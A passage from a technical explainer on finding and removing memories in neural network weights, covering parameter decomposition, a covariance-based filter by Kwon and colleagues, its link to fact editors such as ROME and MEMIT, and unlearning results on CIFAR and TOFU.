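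Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original on naming a company's chief executive, but hardly changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city. This fits the idea that few inputs use flat directions.

The loss of arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as the original, reached the sum 20 + 80 + 160, and gave 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or may calculate them with precise mechanisms that little else uses. The flat directions could contain either, so low curvature shows that a direction is rarely used but not that it holds a memory.

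The method separates memorised material in bulk from shared computation, but it doesn't separate one memorised passage from another. Its directions are poorly suited to that because they are at right angles to one another, whereas the keys of different memories usually overlap. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that the memories are permanently removed, since further training may bring them back.

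### Writing the weights as a sum of components

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) introduced parameter decomposition, which writes all of a network's weights θ as a sum of parts, θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C. The parts don't have to be at right angles to each other. The network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

Their first method used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output for a given input. It then ran the network with only the k most important components and trained them to reproduce the original network's output. To keep the components simple, it penalised the rank of their matrices, which is the number of outer products needed to build each one.

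*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes several problems with this method. Each component is as large as the whole network, so 1,000 components take 1,000 times the memory. Researchers must choose k in advance, and the results depend heavily on that choice. Gradients are also often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed.

Their replacement splits each matrix into outer products:

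W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

This is the same form as a linear associative memory, in which v_c responds to a pattern in the input and u_c is what the component adds to the output. C can be larger than the number of rows or columns in W, so the components can overlap. Training finds them as follows:

1. Small auxiliary networks predict how important each component is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1.
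2. Each component is multiplied by a random number between g and 1. A component with g = 0.2 might shrink to 0.2 of its size, or not at all, while one with g = 1 stays as it is.
3. The network runs with these altered weights, and training penalises any difference from the original output.
4. A further penalty on g pushes the predicted importance of every component towards zero, so g stays high only where removing a component would change the output.

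Random multipliers help detect components that cancel each other out. Suppose one component adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant components at once could miss that these two matter. Random multipliers usually scale the two by different amounts, which changes the score.

The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks, including the toy model of superposition. Researchers can check a decomposition of such a network against the mechanisms they already know, but they can't do this for a language model.

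### A decomposed language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed every weight matrix in the four layers of a small language model. They left out the embedding table, which holds more than half of the model's 67 million parameters. Their version of the method, VPD, searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage, as well as trying random ones. This stricter test makes it harder for a decomposition to pass by having a separate component produce the right output for each training input. Such a decomposition would reproduce the model's behaviour on those inputs perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works.

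VPD split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 components at each position in a text, or about 2% of those in use. Many had a recognisable role, such as responding to certain verbs or helping to complete emoticons. In the attention layers, components typically crossed several heads, the parallel units into which designers divide those layers, so the model's computations did not follow these divisions.

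These components can't correspond one to one with facts. The decomposed matrices contain about 28 million weights, which could store about 56 million bits at the 2 bits per weight measured for biographies. That is enough for about 7 million birth cities. If the model uses even a small part of that capacity for facts, it stores far more facts than it has components. Individual facts might be stored in combinations of components, or in the part of the model's behaviour that the decomposition doesn't reproduce.

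That part is sizable. The original model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) was 2.71. The error was 2.72 with all the components in place and 2.94 with only those judged important for each input. The original model had reached 2.94 after only about 12% of its training computation.

The components judged unimportant were not always safe to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations of them. KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions moved from the original ones, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. They consider this decomposition less robust than it should be, though they don't expect even a good one to withstand every such search, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from many unused components.

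Some components also appeared to combine two unrelated computations, one for inputs pointing along v_c and one for inputs pointing the opposite way. This resembles the earlier example of a single weight that doubles two opposite features. A penalty on components active for many inputs was meant to split such components.

To test whether components help with editing a model, Bushnaq and colleagues changed by hand what one emoticon component writes, so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". They compared this edit with small adapters trained to make the same change. An adapter trained on ten examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit, but was no better on other text. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. The hand edit needed no training examples of its own, although finding the component had required decomposing the model. Bushnaq and colleagues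 describe the task as cherry-picked, because the model seemed to have a few components that dealt only with emoticons.

### Larger models and narrower targets

In a forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, its authors called the paper's method, VPD, "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Later tests suggest that VPD needs changes first. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one matrix from each of three larger models and compared it with their own method, ASPD.

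ASPD first finds sparse features in the model's activations, as a sparse autoencoder does. Each feature then switches one component uvᵀ on or off, and the active components have to reproduce the matrix's output. VPD learns from the model's final output, so in a deep network its training signal has to pass back through many layers.

One test checked whether components have a consistent meaning. A language model received four texts that activated one component and a fifth from another component, and the task was to identify the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

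| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

In another test, Cao and colleagues removed the components most closely linked to a chosen feature and measured the ratio of the change in that feature to the change in all the others. In Qwen-3-8B, this ratio was 6.7 times higher for ASPD components than for the same number of random components. For VPD components, it was no higher than for random ones. Even for ASPD, the ratio was only about 0.05, so most of the measured change was still in other features.

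The comparison is limited because Cao and colleagues were testing their own method against a rival designed to decompose whole models. ASPD also leaves out the training terms that VPD uses to keep components independent when others are removed, so its components are easier to interpret but have weaker guarantees. When Cao and colleagues decomposed all the layers of GPT-2 small, they found a component that responded to the broadcasters NBC, ABC and Fox and passed its signal to another that was active in news contexts generally. Such components correspond more closely to categories than to single facts.

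Decomposing a whole large model also takes a lot of computation, most of it on components unrelated to the memory in question. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, avoid much of this by looking only for the components that process chosen inputs, from one prompt to a large subtask. A single catch-all component, as complex as necessary, handles everything else. They used this method to extract a part of a small language model that deals only with CSS, the language used to style web pages.

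## A filter that separates one memory from shared weights

In parameter decomposition, researchers split a network into components and then work out what each one does. Kwon and colleagues instead choose a memory first, collect inputs that express it, and calculate which part of each layer's weights produces the response to those inputs. This takes one pass of data through the trained network and no further training.

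### From four tests to one loss

Consider a single layer with weights W₀ before learning and W₁ afterwards, so that learning changed them by ΔW = W₁ − W₀. The columns of a matrix X⁺ are the layer's inputs for the target set, and the columns of X⁻ are its inputs for the reference set, all recorded in the trained network. The unknown is W⁺, the part of ΔW that belongs to the target memory. (The plus sign marks the target here. A dagger, †, stands for the pseudoinverse, which appeared as K⁺ in the linear memory.)

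The tests for a memory trace become requirements on the layer's output before its non-linear step:

| Test | Inputs | Change to the weights | Required output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Target | Add W⁺ to W₀ | W₁X⁺ | (W⁺ − ΔW)X⁺ |
| Necessity | Target | Subtract W⁺ from W₁ | W₀X⁺ | (ΔW − W⁺)X⁺ |
| Specificity | Reference | Add W⁺ to W₀ | W₀X⁻ | W⁺X⁻ |
| Specificity | Reference | Subtract W⁺ from W₁ | W₁X⁻ | −W⁺X⁻ |

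Reactivation has no row of its own. It enters through the decision to compare the layer's internal outputs instead of the network's final answers. The squared errors add up to twice

L = ‖(W⁺ − ΔW)X⁺‖² + ‖W⁺X⁻‖²

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of M.

The errors for sufficiency and necessity differ only in sign, so in a single layer, a component that passes one test also passes the other. In animals, the two tests require separate experiments. In a whole network, a component can still pass one test and fail the other, because removing it from one layer changes the next layer's input.

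### Setting the derivative to zero

The solution depends on the inputs only through two matrices:

Σ⁺ = X⁺X⁺ᵀ and Σ⁻ = X⁻X⁻ᵀ

Each matrix is the sum of the outer products xxᵀ over all inputs x in the set, also called an uncentred covariance matrix. For a direction u of length 1, uᵀΣ⁺u is the sum of (u·x)² over the target inputs, which we call the energy of the target along u.

At the minimum of L, the derivative with respect to W⁺ is zero:

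2(W⁺ − ΔW)Σ⁺ + 2W⁺Σ⁻ = 0

Moving the known term to the right gives

W⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻) = ΔWΣ⁺

and so

W⁺ = ΔW Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

If Σ⁺ + Σ⁻ is invertible, the dagger means the ordinary inverse. It isn't invertible if no input has a component along some direction, for example because one neuron in the previous layer always outputs zero. The pseudoinverse then inverts the matrix along the directions that the inputs use and gives zero along the rest. For example, the pseudoinverse of diag(5, 0), the diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 5 and 0, is diag(0.2, 0). When Σ⁺ + Σ⁻ isn't invertible, many matrices minimise L, and the formula picks the one with the smallest entries overall. In practice, Kwon and colleagues treat any singular value below a millionth of the largest as zero.

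The formula has the form W⁺ = ΔW P, with P = Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†. Since W⁺x = ΔW(Px), P filters the input: it passes the part of x that is characteristic of the target and suppresses the rest.

The two covariance matrices take little memory to collect, because a program can add up the outer products batch by batch and discard the examples as it goes. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, one matrix takes 67 megabytes in single precision, however many examples went into it.

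### An exact separation of overlapping inputs

Suppose the target set has one input, (1, 0), and the reference set has one input, (0.6, 0.8). They are the two keys from the earlier example of a linear memory, with an overlap of 0.6. Write a matrix as a list of its rows. Then

Σ⁺ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

Σ⁻ = [[0.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]

(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)† = [[1, −0.75], [−0.75, 2.125]]

P = [[1, −0.75], [0, 0]]

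The filter leaves the target input (1, 0) unchanged. For the reference input, the first entry of the result is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, and the second is also zero. The component W⁺ therefore gives the full response to the target and zero response to the reference, even though the two inputs overlap.

The top row of P is the first key's detector from the linear memory. Applying the filter to the matrix that stored both pairs without crosstalk, with rows (0.6, 0.55) and (0.8, −1.35), gives the first memory's component, with rows (0.6, −0.45) and (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting that component leaves a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, −0.75), which returns zero for the first key and still returns (0.8, −0.6) for the second.

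The filter needs only inputs that call up the memory, because the weights supply the value, whereas deleting a memory from a linear layer seemed to require its exact key and value. The separation is exact if no nonzero weighted sum of target inputs equals a weighted sum of reference inputs. As in the linear memory, though, exact separation is sensitive to small errors when the target and reference inputs are very similar.

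### A partial separation

Real categories contain many varied inputs, and cats and dogs share most of the directions in which they vary. Suppose the target inputs have energies of 4 and 1 along two perpendicular directions and the reference inputs have energies of 1 and 4:

Σ⁺ = diag(4, 1) and Σ⁻ = diag(1, 4)

The sum is diag(5, 5), and the filter is diag(0.8, 0.2). The filter scales each direction by the target's share of the energy in that direction. In general, when the two covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors, the filter scales an eigenvector with target energy s and reference energy r by s/(s + r).

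No filter can separate these two sets completely. The table compares how much is lost under four choices of W⁺ when ΔW is the identity matrix, which makes the layer copy its input.

| W⁺ | Error on the target | Error on the reference | Total loss L |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(0, 0), assign nothing | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| diag(1, 1), assign everything | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| diag(1, 0), assign the first direction | 1 | 1 | 2 |
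| diag(0.8, 0.2), the filter | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Subtracting the filter's component leaves 20% of the target's response along the first direction and 80% of its response along the second. The reference keeps the same fractions, but it loses less overall because most of its energy lies along the second direction. Kwon and colleagues also let the edit's strength vary by subtracting αW⁺. At α = 1.25, the response along the first direction vanishes for both the target and the reference, and larger values of α reverse its sign.

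They call P a soft projection. Applying a true projection twice has the same effect as applying it once, as with the filter in the two-key example. The filter diag(0.8, 0.2) is not a true projection, because applying it twice gives diag(0.64, 0.04).

The shares also depend on how many examples each set contains, since the covariance matrices are sums, not averages. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. If all the classes have the same average energy per image along some direction, the cat component receives a tenth of that direction. With only 500 images from each of the other classes, there would be 5,000 cat images and 4,500 reference images, and the cat component would receive 53%. The same memory in the same network can therefore have quite different components depending on the reference set.

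### The full weights instead of the change

In most of their experiments, Kwon and colleagues don't use ΔW. They argue that random starting weights contain almost no useful structure, treat W₀ as zero, and put the full trained matrix W into the formula:

W⁺ = W Σ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

Necessity therefore now means that removing the component should eliminate the layer's response to the target, not restore the response from before learning.

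The change is larger for a language model fine-tuned on new facts. Its weights before fine-tuning already contain grammar and general knowledge, and the formula assigns part of these to the target if the target inputs use them. But in the test by Kwon and colleagues, replacing W with the change from fine-tuning made the edit work much worse.

The filter P depends only on the layer's inputs, so multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives a component, even if the layer is untrained. If P were multiplied by the true ΔW instead, an untrained layer would have no component, because its ΔW is zero. A component calculated from the full weights is therefore not in itself evidence that the layer learned anything about the target.

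The component can also differ from the change that learning made to the weights. In the two-key example, the plain sum of outer products had rows (1.08, 0.64) and (0.44, −0.48), and the first memory contributed the outer product with rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0). The filter gives a component with rows (1.08, −0.81) and (0.44, −0.33), because it assigns the layer's whole current response to the first key to that memory, including the crosstalk from the second memory. Replacing ΔW with W doesn't cause this difference, because the starting weights were zero.

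Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They say their method identifies part of the trained network by its function and does not reconstruct what a memory contributed during learning. This claim is narrower than Kwon's own description of a memory trace as the difference between the weights before and after learning.

### Why the constraint cannot be hard

*AI Engram* states that its formula is the best solution under the hard constraint W⁺X⁻ = 0, which means the component has no effect on any reference input. This is true in the two-key example but not in general. If the reference inputs span the whole input space, every input is a weighted sum of them, so a matrix that gives zero for all of them must be zero, and the constraint allows only W⁺ = 0. In the example with diag(1, 4), the reference inputs span the plane, but the formula gives diag(0.8, 0.2) instead of zero.

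The mismatch arises in the derivation in the paper's appendix. It starts from the constrained problem and sets up the standard conditions for a minimum, which include W⁺X⁻ = 0. It then replaces these conditions with a different set of equations:

W⁺[X⁺ X⁻] = [ΔWX⁺ 0]

These equations require both a perfect target response and a zero reference response, and in general no matrix satisfies both. The appendix solves them with a pseudoinverse, which gives the least-squares fit when there is no exact solution. That fit minimizes L, which penalizes effects on the reference inputs but does not forbid them. Kwon and colleagues do say that the result acts as a soft filter despite the strict constraint, so the dispute is about how they state the result, not the formula they use.

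We can see how the two problems are related by increasing the penalty. Multiplying the reference term in L by a number λ changes the filter for the second example to diag(4/(4 + λ), 1/(1 + 4λ)).

| Weight λ on the reference term | Share of the first direction | Share of the second direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

As λ grows, the solution approaches the hard-constraint solution, which here removes nothing. In the two-key example, the filter is the same for every λ because its effect on the reference is already zero.

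Work on editing facts in language models suggests that large reference sets usually span the space. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) discusses a case where 6,400 independent keys are enough to make the covariance matrix invertible, while a popular editor collects its statistics from 44 million tokens. But an invertible matrix can still have directions with very little energy, and a target that stands out along them is easy to separate.

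*AlphaEdit* (2024) uses a hard constraint of this kind. It projects each change Δ onto the null space of the preserved keys K₀, the set of directions orthogonal to all of those keys, so that ΔK₀ = 0. But Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so the true null space contains only the zero vector. In practice, the method treats singular values below a threshold such as 0.02 as zero, so each edit has a small effect on the preserved keys.

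Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined that threshold in *FisherEdit*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In the layer they plotted, only a few dozen directions exceeded it, so the projection removed almost nothing. Switching the projection off made little difference to the edits in most of the settings they tried. A stricter threshold protected unrelated facts better, but the edits succeeded much less often because the forbidden directions also carried information needed to store the new facts. No threshold avoids this conflict when both sets of inputs use the same directions.

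### Components that add up by construction

The formula extends to a whole collection of memories. Divide the data into n groups, one for each concept, with covariance matrices Σ₁ to Σₙ and total Σ. The component for concept i is

Wᵢ = WΣᵢΣ†

The covariance matrices add up to Σ, so the components add up to WΣΣ†. The matrix ΣΣ† leaves every input in the span of the data unchanged. The sum of the components therefore equals W on those inputs.

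After calculating one component for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a researcher can subtract any combination of them, which gives 1,023 possible edited networks without any training. Subtracting the components for cats and dogs from a layer, in either order, is the same as subtracting a single component for a combined class of cats and dogs.

Within a layer, the components of Kwon and colleagues' decomposition add up as a consequence of its formula. They would do so for any division of the data, such as grouping images by the last digit of their file names, and even in an untrained network. This linearity is therefore not evidence about how networks organise memory, although Kwon and colleagues present it as a fundamental result.

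The components also need not be at right angles to each other, although the paper describes distinct concepts that way when it discusses adding and subtracting facial attributes. In the second example, with W as the identity, the components are diag(0.8, 0.2) and diag(0.2, 0.8). Treated as lists of weights, they have a cosine similarity of 0.47. With the same W, the two components in the first example have a cosine similarity of −0.36, even though their separation is exact. Components can share weights and still have separate effects on the inputs in question, as in the early example of a neuron with two weights.

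Additivity also fails across layers. Suppose a signal passes through two linear layers, and the component for concept A accounts for 20% of each layer's response to it. Removing A from both layers leaves 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the signal, a loss of 36 percentage points. If concept B accounts for another 20% in each layer, removing both concepts leaves 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, a loss of 64 points, whereas the separate losses add up to 72. Non-linear steps between layers make the combined effect even harder to predict, so only an experiment can show whether removing several components removes just those abilities.

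### When the memory is a single example

Nothing in the derivation requires the target set to be a category. It can be one photograph x, with all the other training images as the reference set. The covariance matrix of the target is then xxᵀ, and the component's response to the photograph is

W⁺x = Wx · (xᵀΣ†x)

The number xᵀΣ†x, known in statistics as leverage, lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the response to x that the formula assigns to x alone. Over all the training images, the shares add up to the number of independent directions in the data, which can't exceed the number of inputs to the layer. With 50,000 images and 512 inputs, the average share is therefore at most about 1%, so subtracting a typical image's component would leave about 99% of the layer's response to that image.

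An unusual image can have a much larger share. If it is the only image that uses some direction, its share of that direction is 1, and the formula isolates it completely. This fits the toy models that stored training examples in their own directions. The target set for a category such as "cat" contains thousands of images, which together can dominate a direction even if no single image does.

### The same formula as a step of gradient descent

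Kwon and colleagues also derive their formula by starting from the effect of weight changes on a network's predictions, which the Fisher information matrix F measures. If u is a list of small changes to the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½uᵀFu, as Yang and colleagues set out in their own derivation. A small step in a direction with high Fisher information changes the predictions a lot.

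Ordinary gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most for a given change in the weights. Natural gradient descent instead takes the step that lowers it most for a given change in predictions, which means multiplying the gradient by the inverse of F. In a large network, F is far too big to calculate, so Kwon and colleagues simplify it with three assumptions:

- Layers are independent, so the effects of changing two layers simply add up.
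- Within a layer, the inputs are independent of the gradients at its output. This is the K-FAC approximation, which Merullo and colleagues also used to sort directions by curvature.
- Output curvature is isotropic, meaning that a change of a given size in the layer's output matters equally in every direction.

Under these assumptions, the Fisher matrix for a layer depends only on Σ⁺ + Σ⁻. The squared distance between two weight matrices is then proportional to the total squared difference between their outputs on the data.

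Now take as a forgetting objective the layer's total squared response to the target, ‖WX⁺‖². Its ordinary gradient is 2WΣ⁺. The natural gradient is proportional to

WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

which is W⁺. Subtracting the component is thus the same as taking one step of natural gradient descent towards forgetting the target.

The natural gradient can differ greatly from the ordinary gradient. Suppose the target has an energy of 4 along one direction, where the reference has 96, and an energy of 1 along a second direction, which the reference never uses. With W as the identity, the ordinary gradient is four times as large along the first direction, where a change would do the most damage to the reference. The natural gradient has sizes of 0.04 and 1, so nearly all of the change is along the direction that only the target uses.

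This result supports the direction of the edit more than its size. Kwon and colleagues call the edit a unit step, but their calculation drops constants that determine how long a unit step is. The Fisher approximation also holds for small changes, while silencing a memory is meant to be a large change, at least for the target inputs.

Another flaw in their main theorem on this subject is that it links the Fisher distance to the problem with the hard constraint W⁺X⁻ = 0, which the formula generally doesn't solve. The natural-gradient result avoids this flaw because it doesn't use that constraint.

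Isotropic curvature sounds like the least realistic assumption, but the estimator can do without it. Suppose output directions matter unequally, as described by an invertible matrix G, and weight both errors in L accordingly. Setting the derivative to zero gives

G[(W⁺ − ΔW)Σ⁺ + W⁺Σ⁻] = 0

and G cancels. The natural-gradient result survives as well if the forgetting objective uses the same weighting. The cancellation fails if different outputs matter for the target and for the reference, because there are then two matrices in place of one G. That is quite plausible in a real network. The output directions that distinguish breeds of cat need not be the ones that distinguish makes of lorry.

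### The same algebra in fact editors

Researchers had used closely related formulas to edit models several years earlier. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, which changes one fact at a time by editing a single weight matrix. It runs in three stages:

1. It finds the key k by averaging the matrix's input at the end of the subject's name over a set of texts. Random openings of 2 to 10 tokens make the average less dependent on context.
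2. It searches by gradient descent for a value v that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts about the subject in general.
3. It changes the matrix so that k produces exactly v, with as little effect as possible on the outputs for other keys.

The last stage has a closed form. With C as the covariance matrix of ordinary keys, estimated from Wikipedia text, the change is

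Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is a single outer product. If C is diag(1, 4) and k is (1, 1), the second factor is (0.8, 0.2), so the edit relies mainly on the direction that other keys use less. Using k itself would give (0.5, 0.5) and increase the total squared change in the other keys' outputs by about 56%.

ROME imposes a hard constraint on the new memory but only penalizes errors on the old ones. The constraint is easy to satisfy because there is just one new key.

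Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. It drops the exact requirement and treats new and old memories alike as terms in a least-squares problem. With the new keys in K₁ and their required values in M₁, the solution is

Δ = (M₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys, multiplied by a weight λ that is typically 15,000. Now require the value zero for every new key. The change becomes

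Δ = −WK₁K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

With K₁ as the target inputs and C₀ as the reference covariance, this is exactly −W⁺. Removing a memory with Kwon and colleagues' formula is therefore the same operation as a MEMIT edit that requires zero output for the target. They show in an appendix that their solution follows from this template. The weight λ explicitly sets the balance between target and reference inputs, which in their version depends on the relative sizes of the two sets.

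Replacing the hard constraint on new facts with a soft one seems to matter little in practice. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) showed that ROME and MEMIT optimise the same objective apart from this difference. The paper also introduced a version of ROME that edits many facts at once under the hard constraint, and it performed about as well as MEMIT.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) applied a similar formula to text-to-image models in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. Their method, UCE, edits the matrices through which the text influences the image. To erase an artist's style, it makes the artist's name produce the output for a general word such as "art". Researchers list the concepts to preserve, but a short list may not span the input space, so UCE also preserves every coordinate axis to some extent. This adds a multiple of the identity matrix, λI, to the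 matrix that UCE inverts.

| Method | Required output for the target | Protection for other inputs | Weights edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | A new value, exactly | Least-squares penalty | One matrix |
| MEMIT | New values, approximately | Least-squares penalty with weight λ | One matrix in each of several layers |
| UCE | Another concept's output, approximately | Least-squares penalty, plus λI | Matrices that link text to image |
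| Kwon and colleagues | Zero, approximately | Least-squares penalty | Nearly all linear layers |

Kwon and colleagues found that their estimator removed facts from a language model better than UCE did. They suggest this is mainly because UCE's λI term disturbs every direction, whereas the pseudoinverse in their estimator discards only directions with almost no energy. But λ changes a direction's share from s/(s + r) to s/(s + r + λ), which matters only where the total energy, s + r, is not much larger than λ. Their search for the best version of UCE also included λ = 0, where the two formulas are identical if the required output is zero and the matrix is invertible. In this comparison, their own method also adjusted the strength of the edit separately for each layer, which could explain part of the difference.

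### Editing every layer at once

More importantly, the older editors change fewer layers at once. ROME edits one matrix, and MEMIT edits a short run of layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Kwon and colleagues calculate components for nearly all of a network's linear layers from the same pass over the data and can subtract them all at once.

They justify this on the grounds that the required output is zero, whatever the other layers do. If the aim were to restore the response from before fine-tuning, the edits would have to be calculated layer by layer, because the right output for each layer would depend on the edits to the layers before it.

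This removes only part of the dependence. The covariance matrices come from the unedited network, but removing a component from the first layer changes the inputs to the second. If the first layer no longer responds to cats, cat pictures give the second layer inputs that its filter was not calculated for. Inputs for the reference set also shift wherever the separation is only partial. The filter is optimal for each layer in the original network, but not necessarily for the edited network as a whole. To account for this, MEMIT edits its layers in order and records new activations after each edit.

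## What removing a separated memory does to the rest

Kwon and colleagues tested their filter by subtracting components from whole trained networks and measuring what the networks could no longer do.

### Matching a network that never saw the class

An ideal removal would leave the same network as training from scratch without the target data. Kwon and colleagues removed class 0 (aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, apples in CIFAR-100) from two image classifiers and compared each with a retrained network, using a score called Tug-of-War:

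ToW = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)

Each d is the difference in accuracy between the edited and the retrained network: d₁ on the training images of the removed class, d₂ on the other training images and d₃ on the full test set. If the differences are 2, 1 and 3 percentage points, the score is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.94.

This score depends only on the networks' answers, so they also measured how easily clustering the internal features separates the removed class from the rest. This separability should be close to the retrained network's.

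| Method | ToW, CIFAR-10 | Separability, CIFAR-10 | ToW, CIFAR-100 | Separability, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 0.999 | 0.410 | 0.985 | 0.525 |
| Subtract the component, α = 1 | 0.930 | 0.379 | 0.988 | 0.573 |
| Subtract the component, tuned α | 0.984 | 0.611 | 0.983 | 0.496 |
| Fine-tune on the other classes | 0.952 | 0.547 | 0.860 | 0.585 |
| SalUn (train selected weights on wrong labels) | 0.878 | 0.911 | 0.980 | 0.634 |

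The first row compares retrained networks that started from different random seeds, so it shows how much the score varies without any editing. On CIFAR-10, the tuned edit came closest to retraining, and its score of 0.984 means none of the three accuracies differed by more than 1.6 points on average. On CIFAR-100, the top scores are too close to rank the methods. The untuned edit even scored higher than the retrained networks did against each other.

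The CIFAR-10 results also show a conflict between matching the retrained network's accuracy and matching its internal features. The tuned strength, α = 0.6, gave the best match in accuracy but left aeroplanes easier to separate from other classes than in the retrained network. At α = 1, separability was about the same as in the retrained network, but the accuracies matched less well. The tuning is also a problem in practice, because Kwon and colleagues chose the strength that maximised ToW, which requires the retrained network that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. They tuned the rival methods in the same way.

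A high ToW score doesn't require removing anything from the network. Blocking the output for "aeroplane" would reduce accuracy on aeroplanes to zero and leave the other answers almost unchanged, so it should score close to 1. Including this trivial edit in the table would show how much of each score comes from hiding an answer.

The comparison with retraining covers only one class per dataset, but Kwon and colleagues also removed every class in turn from classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on the removed class and hardly changed on the others. Removing groups of 20 classes from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes gave a similar result. Components don't add up exactly across layers, but in this test that didn't visibly damage the other groups.

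### Related memories lose the most

CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 families of five, one of which contains five kinds of tree. Kwon and colleagues removed each class from a ResNet-18 and measured how much accuracy the other 99 lost. Classes in the same family as the removed class lost 0.80 percentage points on average, and classes in other families lost almost nothing. Within a family, the loss grew steadily with the similarity between a class's average input and that of the removed class.

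This loss is small. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so a related class lost less than one correct answer on average. But the average could hide some damage. If the network can no longer answer "maple", it may now correctly classify some oaks that it used to mistake for maples, which would offset any oaks it newly gets wrong. Counting the two kinds of change separately would show whether this happens.

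Removing a memory might do more damage to related memories because the network represents them similarly, or because the data themselves are harder to tell apart. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data fixed and changed the network. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia articles. The models differed in the share of training steps, from none to all, during which biology articles could update only a small group of weights. Restricting the updates made the models' internal representations of biology more distinct from those of other topics.

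They then made each model forget biology using three standard methods, none of which was Kwon and colleagues' filter. The table compares the models at the same level of forgetting, where the prediction loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

| Unlearning method | Damage to other topics in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled ones |
|---|---|
| Raise the loss on biology while training on other topics (WGA) | about 4 times |
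| Scramble the internal activations for biology (RMU) | about 4 times |
| Push the weights away from their old values while training on other topics (WDR) | about 1.3 times |

The WDR result is weak because the error ranges overlap. Unlearning damaged knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science more than knowledge of unrelated topics, partly because the unlearning methods did not train on articles in those fields to protect them. The experiment rules out differences in data or method as the cause, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than the overlap between topics. It also concentrated biology knowledge in a few weights, which could by itself make removal easier.

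### Invented authors in a language model

TOFU is an unlearning benchmark of questions and answers about fictitious authors. Because these authors don't exist, whatever a model can answer about them comes from fine-tuning. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the whole dataset and then tried to remove a tenth of it from the model. For comparison, they used a model fine-tuned only on the other nine tenths.

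The benchmark gives a model three scores from 0 to 1, for forgetting the removed answers (memorisation), keeping its other abilities (utility) and hiding that it ever saw the removed data (privacy). The overall score is their harmonic mean, so one low score reduces it a lot. In the last column, 1 means the model reproduces the removed answers as exactly as it did before the edit, and 0 means it does so only as often as the comparison model.

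| Method | Overall | Memorisation | Utility | Privacy | Exact memorisation left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltPO (iterative training) | 0.955 | 0.925 | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.095 |
| Filter, strength adapted to each layer | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.926 | 0.645 | 0.028 |
| Filter, α = 0.6 everywhere | 0.698 | 0.918 | 0.880 | 0.483 | 0.007 |
| UCE | 0.659 | 0.901 | 0.951 | 0.418 | 0.135 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.584 | 0.900 | 0.678 | 0.392 | 0.128 |

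AltPO, which trains the model to prefer alternative answers, had the best overall score. The filter suppressed exact memorisation more thoroughly and took about 2 minutes instead of tens of minutes, with about one thirtieth of the computation. It also did better than the other two methods that need no iterative unlearning. Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the pretrained model on the data to be forgotten and subtracts the resulting change in the weights.

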